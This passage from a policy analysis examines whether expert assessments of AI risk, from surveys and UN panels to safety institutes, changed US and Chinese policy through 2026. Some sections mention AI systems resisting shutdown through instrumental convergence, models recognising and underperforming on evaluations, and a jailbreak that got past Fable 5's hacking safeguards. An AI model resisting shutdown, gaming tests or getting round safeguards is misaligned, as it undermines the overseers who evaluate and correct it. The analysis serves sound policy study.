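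Surveys show that AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the median answer was 5% or 10%. Only about 15% of those invited took part, so the figures may not represent the field. AI has also advanced a great deal since the survey.

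In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Safety researchers often use this idea to explain why a system might resist control, so most of the experts agreed that concern was warranted without knowing a standard argument for it.

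Haas also requires members to agree on how possible policies lead to outcomes. Ozone scientists could tell governments that smaller CFC emissions would mean less chlorine in the stratosphere. AI experts cannot yet tell governments much about what a given policy would do. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found little evidence of whether they work. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) says that scientists have not reached a consensus on what AI is or what effects it can have.

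The network is probably weakest on the third requirement, common standards of validity. Most evidence about a new model comes from evaluations, in which testers give the model tasks and score the results. A high score may mean that the answers were in the model's training data, and a low score on a dangerous task may mean that the model recognised the test. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive.

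Experts also disagree about who should have to prove what. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with its help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed a treaty limiting AI training, think developers should have to prove that a model is safe. If a test is inconclusive, development would continue under Righetti's approach and stop under Miotti and Wasil's.

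The companies' role in producing the evidence makes this harder. The UN panel warns that developers mostly design the safety tests of their own systems and choose which results to share. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel itself relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, without explaining how it corrects for where that evidence comes from. They also object that the panel presents a "broad consensus", although its mandate also requires it to document disagreements.

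Haas's last requirement is a common policy enterprise, which both official bodies deliberately avoid. The safety report makes no policy recommendations, and the UN panel's co-chairs declined to make any because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The Dialogues do campaign for particular policies, but researchers who want a treaty disagree about what it should restrict.

Many proposals would regulate models according to the amount of computation used to train them, measured as a number of arithmetic operations. Scholefield and colleagues found these thresholds:

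| Proposal | Rules begin above | Only an international laboratory could develop models above |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ operations | 10²⁴ |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 10²³ |
| Trager and others | 10²⁴ | – |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | – |

The highest starting point is 10,000 times the lowest. Under the first two proposals, only an international laboratory could train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the third, a company could train it subject to regulation. The fourth proposal's computation limit would not cover it, though PauseAI also proposes other criteria. Some of these differences could be a matter of bargaining, but a range this wide suggests disagreement about where the danger begins.

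So AI does not yet have an epistemic community in Haas's full sense. The signatories of the Dialogues come closest, since they share values and a policy aim, but the field has not agreed on the causal beliefs and standards of evidence that such a community needs. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, ozone scientists still disagreed about the size of the loss but agreed on a chemical mechanism that pointed to a definite remedy, whereas AI experts have no equivalent for loss of control.

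### How many of the experts work for AI companies

None of the 33 writers named in the 2026 safety report, apart from its chair, lists a frontier model developer as an employer. Most work at universities or research institutes. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, helped review the draft, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

The UN panel draws its members from companies and governments as well as universities and civil society, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. When the panel was formed, its members included Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Silvio Savarese of Salesforce and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. The panel has not published its members' declarations of interests, so it is hard to say exactly how many come from each sector. It lists its donors, the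 governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much they gave.

Company experts on the ozone treaty's technology panel helped governments move faster, but their firms already faced a 50% cut in CFCs and needed substitutes. AI companies face no comparable treaty limit, so their experts have less reason to help governments find one.

### A proposal to organise consensus

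The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani, who later helped to write the 2026 safety report, argues that the field has no established process for forming a consensus about evidence (*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani 2025). He distinguishes this from producing evidence, which thousands of researchers do, and summarising it, of which he considers the safety report the best example. He wrote before the UN formed its panel.

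Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading annual conference of AI researchers, to take on this task. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers in 2025. Following the IPCC, he would invite nominations widely and have working groups meet repeatedly until they reach reasoned agreement. If they could not agree, the groups would use standard terms for uncertainty and publish dissenting views.

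He doubts that the government summits could do this work, because their purpose changes with the politicians who attend. At Bletchley Park in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said the United States wanted to address the full range of AI risks. At the Paris summit in 2025, her successor, JD Vance, said he had come to talk not about AI safety but about "AI opportunity."

The obvious objection to NeurIPS is that it depends on industry. AI companies provide much of its funding and many of its participants, and some of its leaders work for them. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules, like those the conference already uses when reviewing papers, could manage this. That may work for a technical finding, but it is less convincing for a recommendation that could cost the sponsors a lot of money.

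Speed is a further difficulty. The IPCC takes six or seven years over a full assessment, while the UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a limit of half an hour would rise within a year to between about 1.6 and 4 hours. Developers would have replaced a model before a slow process produced agreement about it. NeurIPS could perhaps settle how to test models more easily than how dangerous the current ones are, because a good test method stays useful longer than the results for a particular model.

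Haas thinks experts need common causal beliefs, shared standards of evidence and posts in a ministry, and even a successful process could give researchers only the first two. Grundmann's criticism of the IPCC also applies, since he thinks its founders relied too much on consensus and too little on campaigning.

### Experts inside government

Several governments gave AI researchers official posts after 2023 by founding AI safety institutes that test models and advise ministers. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada.

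Britain's institute recruited well-known safety researchers. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its chief scientist. Jade Leung, also formerly of OpenAI, became its chief technology officer and later the prime minister's adviser on AI. The institute also supplies most of the safety report's secretariat. Labour kept the institute when it replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. In February 2025 the new government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

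The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, lost more when the government changed. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had worked on AI policy for President Biden, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led research at OpenAI on keeping models aligned with human intentions. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Kelly left a few weeks later. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

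The centre kept testing models, and by May 2026 it had announced agreements with five developers (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). But when President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for access to new models before release, he had the Treasury and two security agencies lead it instead of the centre's experts, and gave the centre's parent agency only a consultative role.

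In both countries, the researchers' job security depended on whether the new government wanted their advice. The election came before both the policy change and the loss of posts, as it did with the American withdrawals from climate agreements, so the loss of posts cannot explain the policy change. Britain is a better test of Haas's argument because its experts stayed while the government became less willing to sign international statements.

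### From Bletchley Park to the Paris Call

The table sets the main assessments and appeals beside what governments did next. The order does not show that one caused the other.

| Assessment or appeal | What governments did next |
|---|---|
| Researchers' open letters and the first International Dialogue, March–October 2023 | 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 |
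| Interim safety report, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement in Seoul, but China did not, May 2024 |
| First full safety report, January 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement in Paris, but Britain and the United States refused, February 2025 |
| Shanghai meeting of the Dialogues, July 2025 | The General Assembly created the UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 |
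| Second full safety report, February 2026 | The General Assembly appointed the panel over American opposition, and more than 80 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi, February 2026 |
| UN panel's preliminary report, 1 July 2026 | 163 delegations met in Geneva, 6–7 July 2026 |
| Calls at Geneva for stronger cooperation | Six countries signed the Paris Call, 9 November 2026 |

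Britain and the United States gave different reasons for refusing to sign the 2025 Paris summit statement. Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. A refusal does not always mean that a state wants weaker rules, because a state can also refuse a text that asks for too little.

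The February 2026 vote to appoint the UN panel is a clearer record of how governments responded. The General Assembly had created the panel six months earlier without a vote, but this time the United States demanded one. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Republic reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Another 72 of the 193 member states neither voted nor abstained.

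The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and objected to UN attempts to regulate "technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said helped manage a state-owned bank. China voted in favour and asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) as a core issue.

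The Geneva dialogue in July was open to every UN member and produced no treaty text. When the panel's report came out, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption, while the EU's representative stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline. The co-chairs' summary lists themes such as closing the gap between countries, protecting children and cooperating internationally, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

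Governments and experts had different priorities for the dialogue. In the more than 1,500 written submissions organisers received beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) likewise describes a meeting concerned with the widening gap between the United States, China and everyone else. Warnings that AI is dangerous do not easily persuade governments whose main fear is being left without it.

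Nearly nine months after the UN vote on the panel, such fears still divided states, and smaller groups began to act separately. The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reports that France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera (2026) in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

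### Signing a declaration and accepting a duty

None of the declarations in the table requires a government to restrict a company. The Paris Call includes promises of outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk. For these texts, the cost to the country (C in the earlier notation) is close to zero. A government can therefore sign even if it thinks AI risks are very unlikely, so we can infer little from its signature about what evidence it has accepted.

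By the same reasoning, American opposition to the panel seems odd, because a panel that only reviews evidence imposes almost no burden on states. The interest-based explanation can account for it if American officials expected the panel to lead to rules on an industry their country leads. The representative's reference to economic competition supports this reading. The United States' endorsement of the New Delhi declaration the same month is also consistent with it, since a voluntary text on trustworthy AI and its benefits posed no threat of such rules.

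Two sets of binding rules exist, but neither followed from these assessments. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, but its members began work on it in 2022, before Bletchley. The convention exempts national security and leaves states considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies. The EU's AI Act is much more demanding and puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. EU negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, five months before the interim safety report.

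In summer 2026, as expert warnings were growing stronger, the EU delayed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months. Those duties mostly cover applications in areas such as employment and education, so the delay is not a direct response to evidence about frontier models. But it does suggest that compliance costs influenced European governments more than the new assessments did.

### Whether an assessment changed any state's position

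To conclude that an assessment changed a government's position, a researcher would need to know what the government wanted before publication and have internal papers showing that officials then used a particular finding. The evidence would be stronger if the same government had stayed in office and the likely cost of the rules and any side payments had not changed.

Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration before the safety report existed, so the declaration fails this test. Individual scientists may deserve some of the credit for it. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made the technology famous, Bengio, Hinton and many others signed public warnings about AI. This resembles Grundmann's account of ozone, in which a few advocates alarmed the public before scientists organised a joint assessment. It also fits the start of Haas's sequence, in which a shock leads officials to look for advice.

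The American change of position in early 2025 is the largest since then, and it went against the assessments. The first full safety report came out less than two weeks before Vance's speech in Paris, after President Trump had already revoked Biden's order, so the report explains neither decision. Britain's refusal to sign the text in Paris came under a different government from the one that had hosted the Bletchley summit, but the new government kept its experts and continued to support the report. It objected to that particular text, and nothing in its objection suggests that ministers had changed their minds about the evidence.

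There is slightly more evidence of expert influence in China. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which policy specialists said that the safety report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. This suggests that Chinese officials read the report and found it useful, but it does not show that China would accept international limits. Official Chinese warnings about loss of control have grown stronger, yet the specialists disagreed about what it would take for Chinese policymakers to treat catastrophic risk seriously.

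The best example comes from California, which cannot sign treaties but is home to most of the leading American developers. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large models, then asked a group of experts for advice. Bommasani and Scott Singer, who both later wrote for the international safety report, were among the lead writers of the group's final report in June 2025. That September Newsom signed a different bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its provisions on public reporting draw on both the Californian and the international reports.

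The order of events is close to what Haas would predict, and the same governor was in office throughout. But the new law was also considerably cheaper for the companies than the one he had vetoed. The experts may have raised his estimate of the danger, q, or shown him a version with a lower cost, C. Either would be influence, but only the first would mean that evidence of harm had changed his position. If the lower cost mattered most, the interest-based explanation fits his decision to sign as well as Haas's does.

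A better test will come in May 2027, when the UN panel's next annual report informs the second Global Dialogue in New York. A researcher could record now which duties each government says it would accept, what it thinks they would cost and which experts advise it, then compare those records with the position the government takes in New York.

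## AI security findings in 2026 and changes in US and Chinese policy

In February 2026 the American government voted against the UN's panel of AI experts. By the end of June it had asked developers to let security agencies test their most capable models before release, and had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that people were already using. No election came between these decisions, so they test the two explanations better than the American reversal of early 2025 does. But a government that feels vulnerable can restrict its own companies without wanting a treaty, and most of what the United States and China did in 2026 was domestic restriction of this kind.

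### The June executive order

President Trump's administration had long treated AI rules as harmful to the country, and officials argued that restrictions would slow American companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes the administration's approach as "innovation first" and cites the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a December 2025 order on a national AI policy.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, traces the change in US policy to that announcement. *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's summary by Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), refers to reports that frontier models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities at scale. Many of these flaws, which let intruders into a system, go unnoticed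 because skilled people take a long time to find them, so a model that can find them is useful to both attackers and defenders.

On 21 May Trump pulled a draft order that would have asked developers to give the government access to new models for up to 90 days before release. Technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, he reportedly feared that the order would hinder American companies in their competition with Chinese models. On 2 June he signed a version that asked for up to 30 days. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, calls the shorter period the most significant change and a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

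These twelve days are unusually good evidence for the interest-based explanation. The president was the same, the evidence about Mythos was much the same, and the security officials who wanted the order had already been there in May. The burden on developers had changed, and Trump had objected to that burden. Haas could reply that there would have been no draft to shorten without those officials.

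The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a process for new models:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
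3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defences.

Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing. The official reason for the order was that advanced AI strengthens the country but raises "new national security considerations". The order does not address loss of control or cooperation with other governments. Three days later, Trump did tell the national security agencies to make sure the AI they adopted was controllable, but in a memorandum meant to speed up its use. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack.

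### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its new Mythos 5 model. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse in hacking, but within days someone had found a jailbreak, or a way around them. Tom's Hardware cites a person close to the White House who said Amazon had reported the jailbreak to the government and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in touch with officials. The Decoder attributes the government's action to warnings from Amazon and five other companies.

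Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, called a meeting of senior White House officials, who spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but the company refused. Shortly after 5 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model without government approval. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality. The company shut off both models for everyone that evening.

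Officials said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said the administration acted reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Senior officials also called the controls a last resort, according to another Fortune report (2026).

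Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that Lutnick's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and said this had uncovered a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

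The government had no agreed standard for settling this disagreement. Ten days earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to develop a classified test, but they had until August to do so. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary for that reason. Officials did have some earlier evidence. Anthropic says the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

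On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to some trusted partners. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 was available again from 1 July. By then the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards. The Free Press Journal reports that, according to Anthropic, the centre's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, the danger on 12 June was probably smaller than officials had thought.

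Hostility towards Anthropic is another possible explanation, but it cannot explain why, two weeks after the withdrawal, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The government did not approve a broad release of that model until July. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a supply chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, which suggests that Anthropic was singled out.

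### Who brought the evidence to officials

Companies supplied most of the evidence that led to American action in 2026.

| Evidence | Who supplied it | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos's hacking abilities, April | Anthropic | Signed the order of 2 June |
| A jailbreak of Fable 5, June | Amazon, reportedly with other companies | Imposed export controls on 12 June |
| Tests of Fable 5's safeguards, June | The Commerce Department's testing centre | Lifted the controls on 30 June |
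| Weaknesses in cryptography, reported by December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Urged a faster move to new standards |

In the AI case, the companies that make the products raised the alarm, about their own products or a rival's. In the ozone case, university scientists raised it, and DuPont accepted the need for limits twelve years later. Neither the international safety report nor the UN panel seems to have played a part in the AI case. The warnings went to officials who ran cybersecurity, intelligence, trade and economic policy, and outside scientists such as Moussouris joined the debate only after the decision.

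Amazon's motives are unclear. It had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from the withdrawal. Amazon has not confirmed that it tested the model. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, a spokesman said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks. A firm that earns money from the technology does not fit Haas's description of experts who share values and a policy aim.

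The security officials fit it better. They want to protect American networks, and they agree on how an intruder gets into a computer. They also have a clearer standard of evidence than researchers who study loss of control, because anyone with access can check whether an attack on software works. Such a check shows what a model can do but not how much it adds to what attackers already have, which was the issue in the Fable dispute. Vinh Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, considers the definition of a covered model the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out.

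On the reading most favourable to Haas, Mythos was a shock that ministers could not interpret themselves, so they turned to security experts. The president then gave the NSA lasting authority to decide which models need special treatment. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI a significant choice. The request to OpenAI suggests that the new practice soon became routine. The president had promised to leave the industry alone, and this shift is what one would expect if experts can change what a government wants.

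On Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's account, the government always wanted American security and an American lead in AI. Mythos led it to raise its estimate of the damage that attacks could do, and it responded with the least burdensome measures available. It rejected 90 days of access but accepted 30, and it withdrew Fable 5, a popular product, for less than three weeks. Fortune (2026) also reports that a Commerce Department spokesman said officials had worked to keep America the global leader while protecting its security.

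The interest-based reading is somewhat stronger, because cost seems to have limited what the administration would accept at each stage, and no official is known to have backed a measure that appeared to cost more than the harm it was meant to prevent. This reading is weakest for 12 June, when officials intervened over a jailbreak whose importance they had not measured. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such interventions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals, and officials accepted that risk. Fear among security advisers may explain their decision better than a weighing of costs.

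### China's warnings and controls

In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay on the global governance of AI. It warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could produce systems with goals of their own that threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the researcher Matt Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, not as a change of policy.

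In September, The Straits Times reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried Anthropic's researchers (*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, describes a safety framework in which the government warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

China's economic planning agency also said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). On 16 October the commerce ministry had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one of the ministry's stated aims was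 to prevent misuse.

The October draft of the export controls looks more like industrial policy, or preparation for bargaining with Washington, than a response to expert warnings. The controls would cover a company that installs a restricted model on computers abroad, but not one that lets foreigners use the same model through a website or an app. A foreign criminal could therefore still use the model, while a foreign competitor would find it harder to obtain the technology. The controls would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases. These exceptions protect Chinese companies' foreign business. The draft came before the *Qiushi* essay, so the essay cannot have prompted it.

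The essay itself is better evidence for Haas. Well-known Chinese scientists have signed the International Dialogues' warnings about loss of control, and the Party's journal has now printed a similar warning. China has no obvious commercial reason to tell its own officials that the technology might end humanity. But to credit the scientists, a researcher would need to know who wrote or commissioned the essay and whose findings they used. Chinese officials could have reached the same view from American companies' warnings, or from the Party's dislike of anything it may not be able to control.

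In an interest-based reading, China is behind the United States and would give up less if both countries slowed down, so it risks little by talking about shared danger and puts pressure on Washington by doing so. The essay appeared a few days before Trump met President Xi Jinping. This reading also has a weakness, because a limit on new models could keep China in second place. A limit might also hurt particular companies. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which the Dialogues' red line on self-improvement might forbid.

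A binding limit on China's own leading developers would be stronger evidence that its government believes the warnings, because it would put China at some disadvantage whatever the United States did. The plan to speed up legislation may lead to such a limit, but the announcement committed the government to very little.

### Talks between Trump and Xi

Xi visited Washington in late September. Afterwards the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had held "in-depth discussions" on AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The two governments agreed on 26 September to set up a formal dialogue, with the next session in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

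On the same day, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared warnings about AI to climate change, which he calls a hoax, and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Two weeks earlier, the day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump had said that such critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026).

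In the earlier notation, Trump assigned a very low q to the catastrophic risks and a high C to losing the American lead. An interest-based explanation predicts that such a president will refuse limits. But he had already accepted pre-release testing for hacking, a danger companies could demonstrate.

Trump met Xi again on November 19, at a summit in Shenzhen, and said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short published account of the meeting adds little. Trump sounded different than he had in September, but his two statements may be compatible, because in September he was objecting to sharing technology with a rival, not to agreeing with that rival on limits.

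Neither the dialogue nor the guardrails has yet obliged either country to restrict a company. Because they require so little, agreeing to them is weak evidence of what either leader believes, as with the declarations governments have signed since Bletchley Park. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that analysts think the two governments' distrust of each other is preventing anything more. Under the interest-based explanation, distrust matters because a limit prevents less damage if the other side is likely to cheat.

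### Why national controls may not lead to a treaty

More alarming evidence can lead a government to protect itself without bringing it closer to an agreement. Suppose AI-assisted attacks would cost a country 2% of its national income if the warnings are right. The government can restrict only its own companies' models, or it can also join a treaty that restricts foreign ones. The figures below are invented, and they count the part of its technological lead that the country would give up as the treaty's cost.

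| | Damage prevented | Cost | Expected benefit if q = 0.5 | Expected benefit if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National controls | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Treaty in addition | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.25% | 0.5% |

This government adopts national controls and refuses the treaty at either probability. It would refuse the treaty even if it were certain of the danger, because its own controls have already removed most of the harm. For ozone, by contrast, the EPA expected the Montreal Protocol to benefit the United States far more than acting alone would, at no extra cost.

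American policy in 2026 resembles the invented example, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's framework for pre-release access leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted there, said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. National controls therefore do little about attacks with foreign models, which leaves some room for an agreement.

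The administration completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, the framework could hinder an agreement under which countries test one another's models. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces do not independently support his conclusion that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. However, a person familiar with the Fable decision used almost the same words to Axios in June.

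### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the result can be practically impossible. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

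The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but a joint statement by three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the flaws seriously threaten state secrets, which must stay safe for decades, but pose little immediate danger to ordinary users. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the administration and the companies coordinated their response after the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

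Haas's explanation fits the speed of this response. Officials could not have discovered the problem themselves, and they quickly adopted the experts' remedy, a faster move to the new standards. But the experts worked for two companies, which named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, so most scientists cannot check the findings. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Other governments had to take an American announcement on trust. Such evidence is a poor basis for the common understanding that Haas thinks leads states to cooperate.

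Countries can also mostly fix the problem on their own, since each can replace its own encryption without anyone else's consent. The findings may still have made officials more willing to talk to China by suggesting that a Chinese laboratory could make the same discovery. The companies mentioned this possibility themselves, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs".

It is too early to know whether the discoveries have changed any government's position on a treaty. Even the order of events is uncertain, because the companies are not publishing exact dates and say only that they made the discoveries "in recent months". Trump may have learned of the weaknesses before or after he talked to Xi about guardrails on 19 November. If he already knew, new evidence of danger could explain why he sounded more willing to cooperate than in September. If he did not, bargaining is a more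 likely explanation. The dates of his security briefings would help to settle the question, as would any estimates officials gave him of what joint limits would cost.

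## Which AI evidence would move which states

Most of the states that accepted binding limits early could meet them cheaply or had a lot of damage to avoid. Some also had well-placed experts, but so did some states that refused. The table compares the main cases, and its last column is based on judgement.

| Case | Who moved first | What came just before | Had costs fallen? | Did experts hold office? | Which account fits better |
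|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean pollution from land, 1980–83 | Tunisia and France, with Algeria and Egypt soon after | A UN report of 1978; fish kills in Algeria | UNEP paid for equipment, and duties were vague | In Algeria and Egypt, not in France | Haas on timing, interests on the decision to join |
| First CFC cuts, 1987 | Nordic countries, then the United States | The ozone hole; DuPont's support for limits | Not yet, but DuPont expected to profit from substitutes | In the United States | Interests, using experts' estimates |
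| CFC phase-out, 1990 | The European Community, among others | The Ozone Trends Panel | Yes | On the treaty's own panels | Both |
| Sulphur, 1985 | Nordic countries, then West Germany | Reports of dying forests | Already low for most who joined | In Britain, which refused | Interests, but only for pushers |
| Climate, 1997–2015 | Germany and the Netherlands | IPCC reports | Partly, by 2015 | As advisers under government control | Interests, weakly |
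| Forests, 1992 | Nobody obtained a treaty | Decades of forest surveys | No | Little evidence | Interests |
| AI declarations, 2023–26 | Britain | ChatGPT; scientists' warnings | Close to zero throughout | In a few new institutes | Neither, because signing cost so little |
| American AI controls, 2026 | The United States | Mythos; the Fable 5 jailbreak | Yes, from 90 days' access to 30 | Security officials | Interests, slightly |

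The interest-based explanation does better in more of the cases, partly because experts' findings, such as the forecasts of ozone loss, can serve as data for it too. No case shows a state with little to gain accepting an expensive duty after experts took over the relevant ministry, which is the evidence that would help Haas most. Algeria comes closest, but the protocol it joined was cheap.

### Damage and cost when states compete

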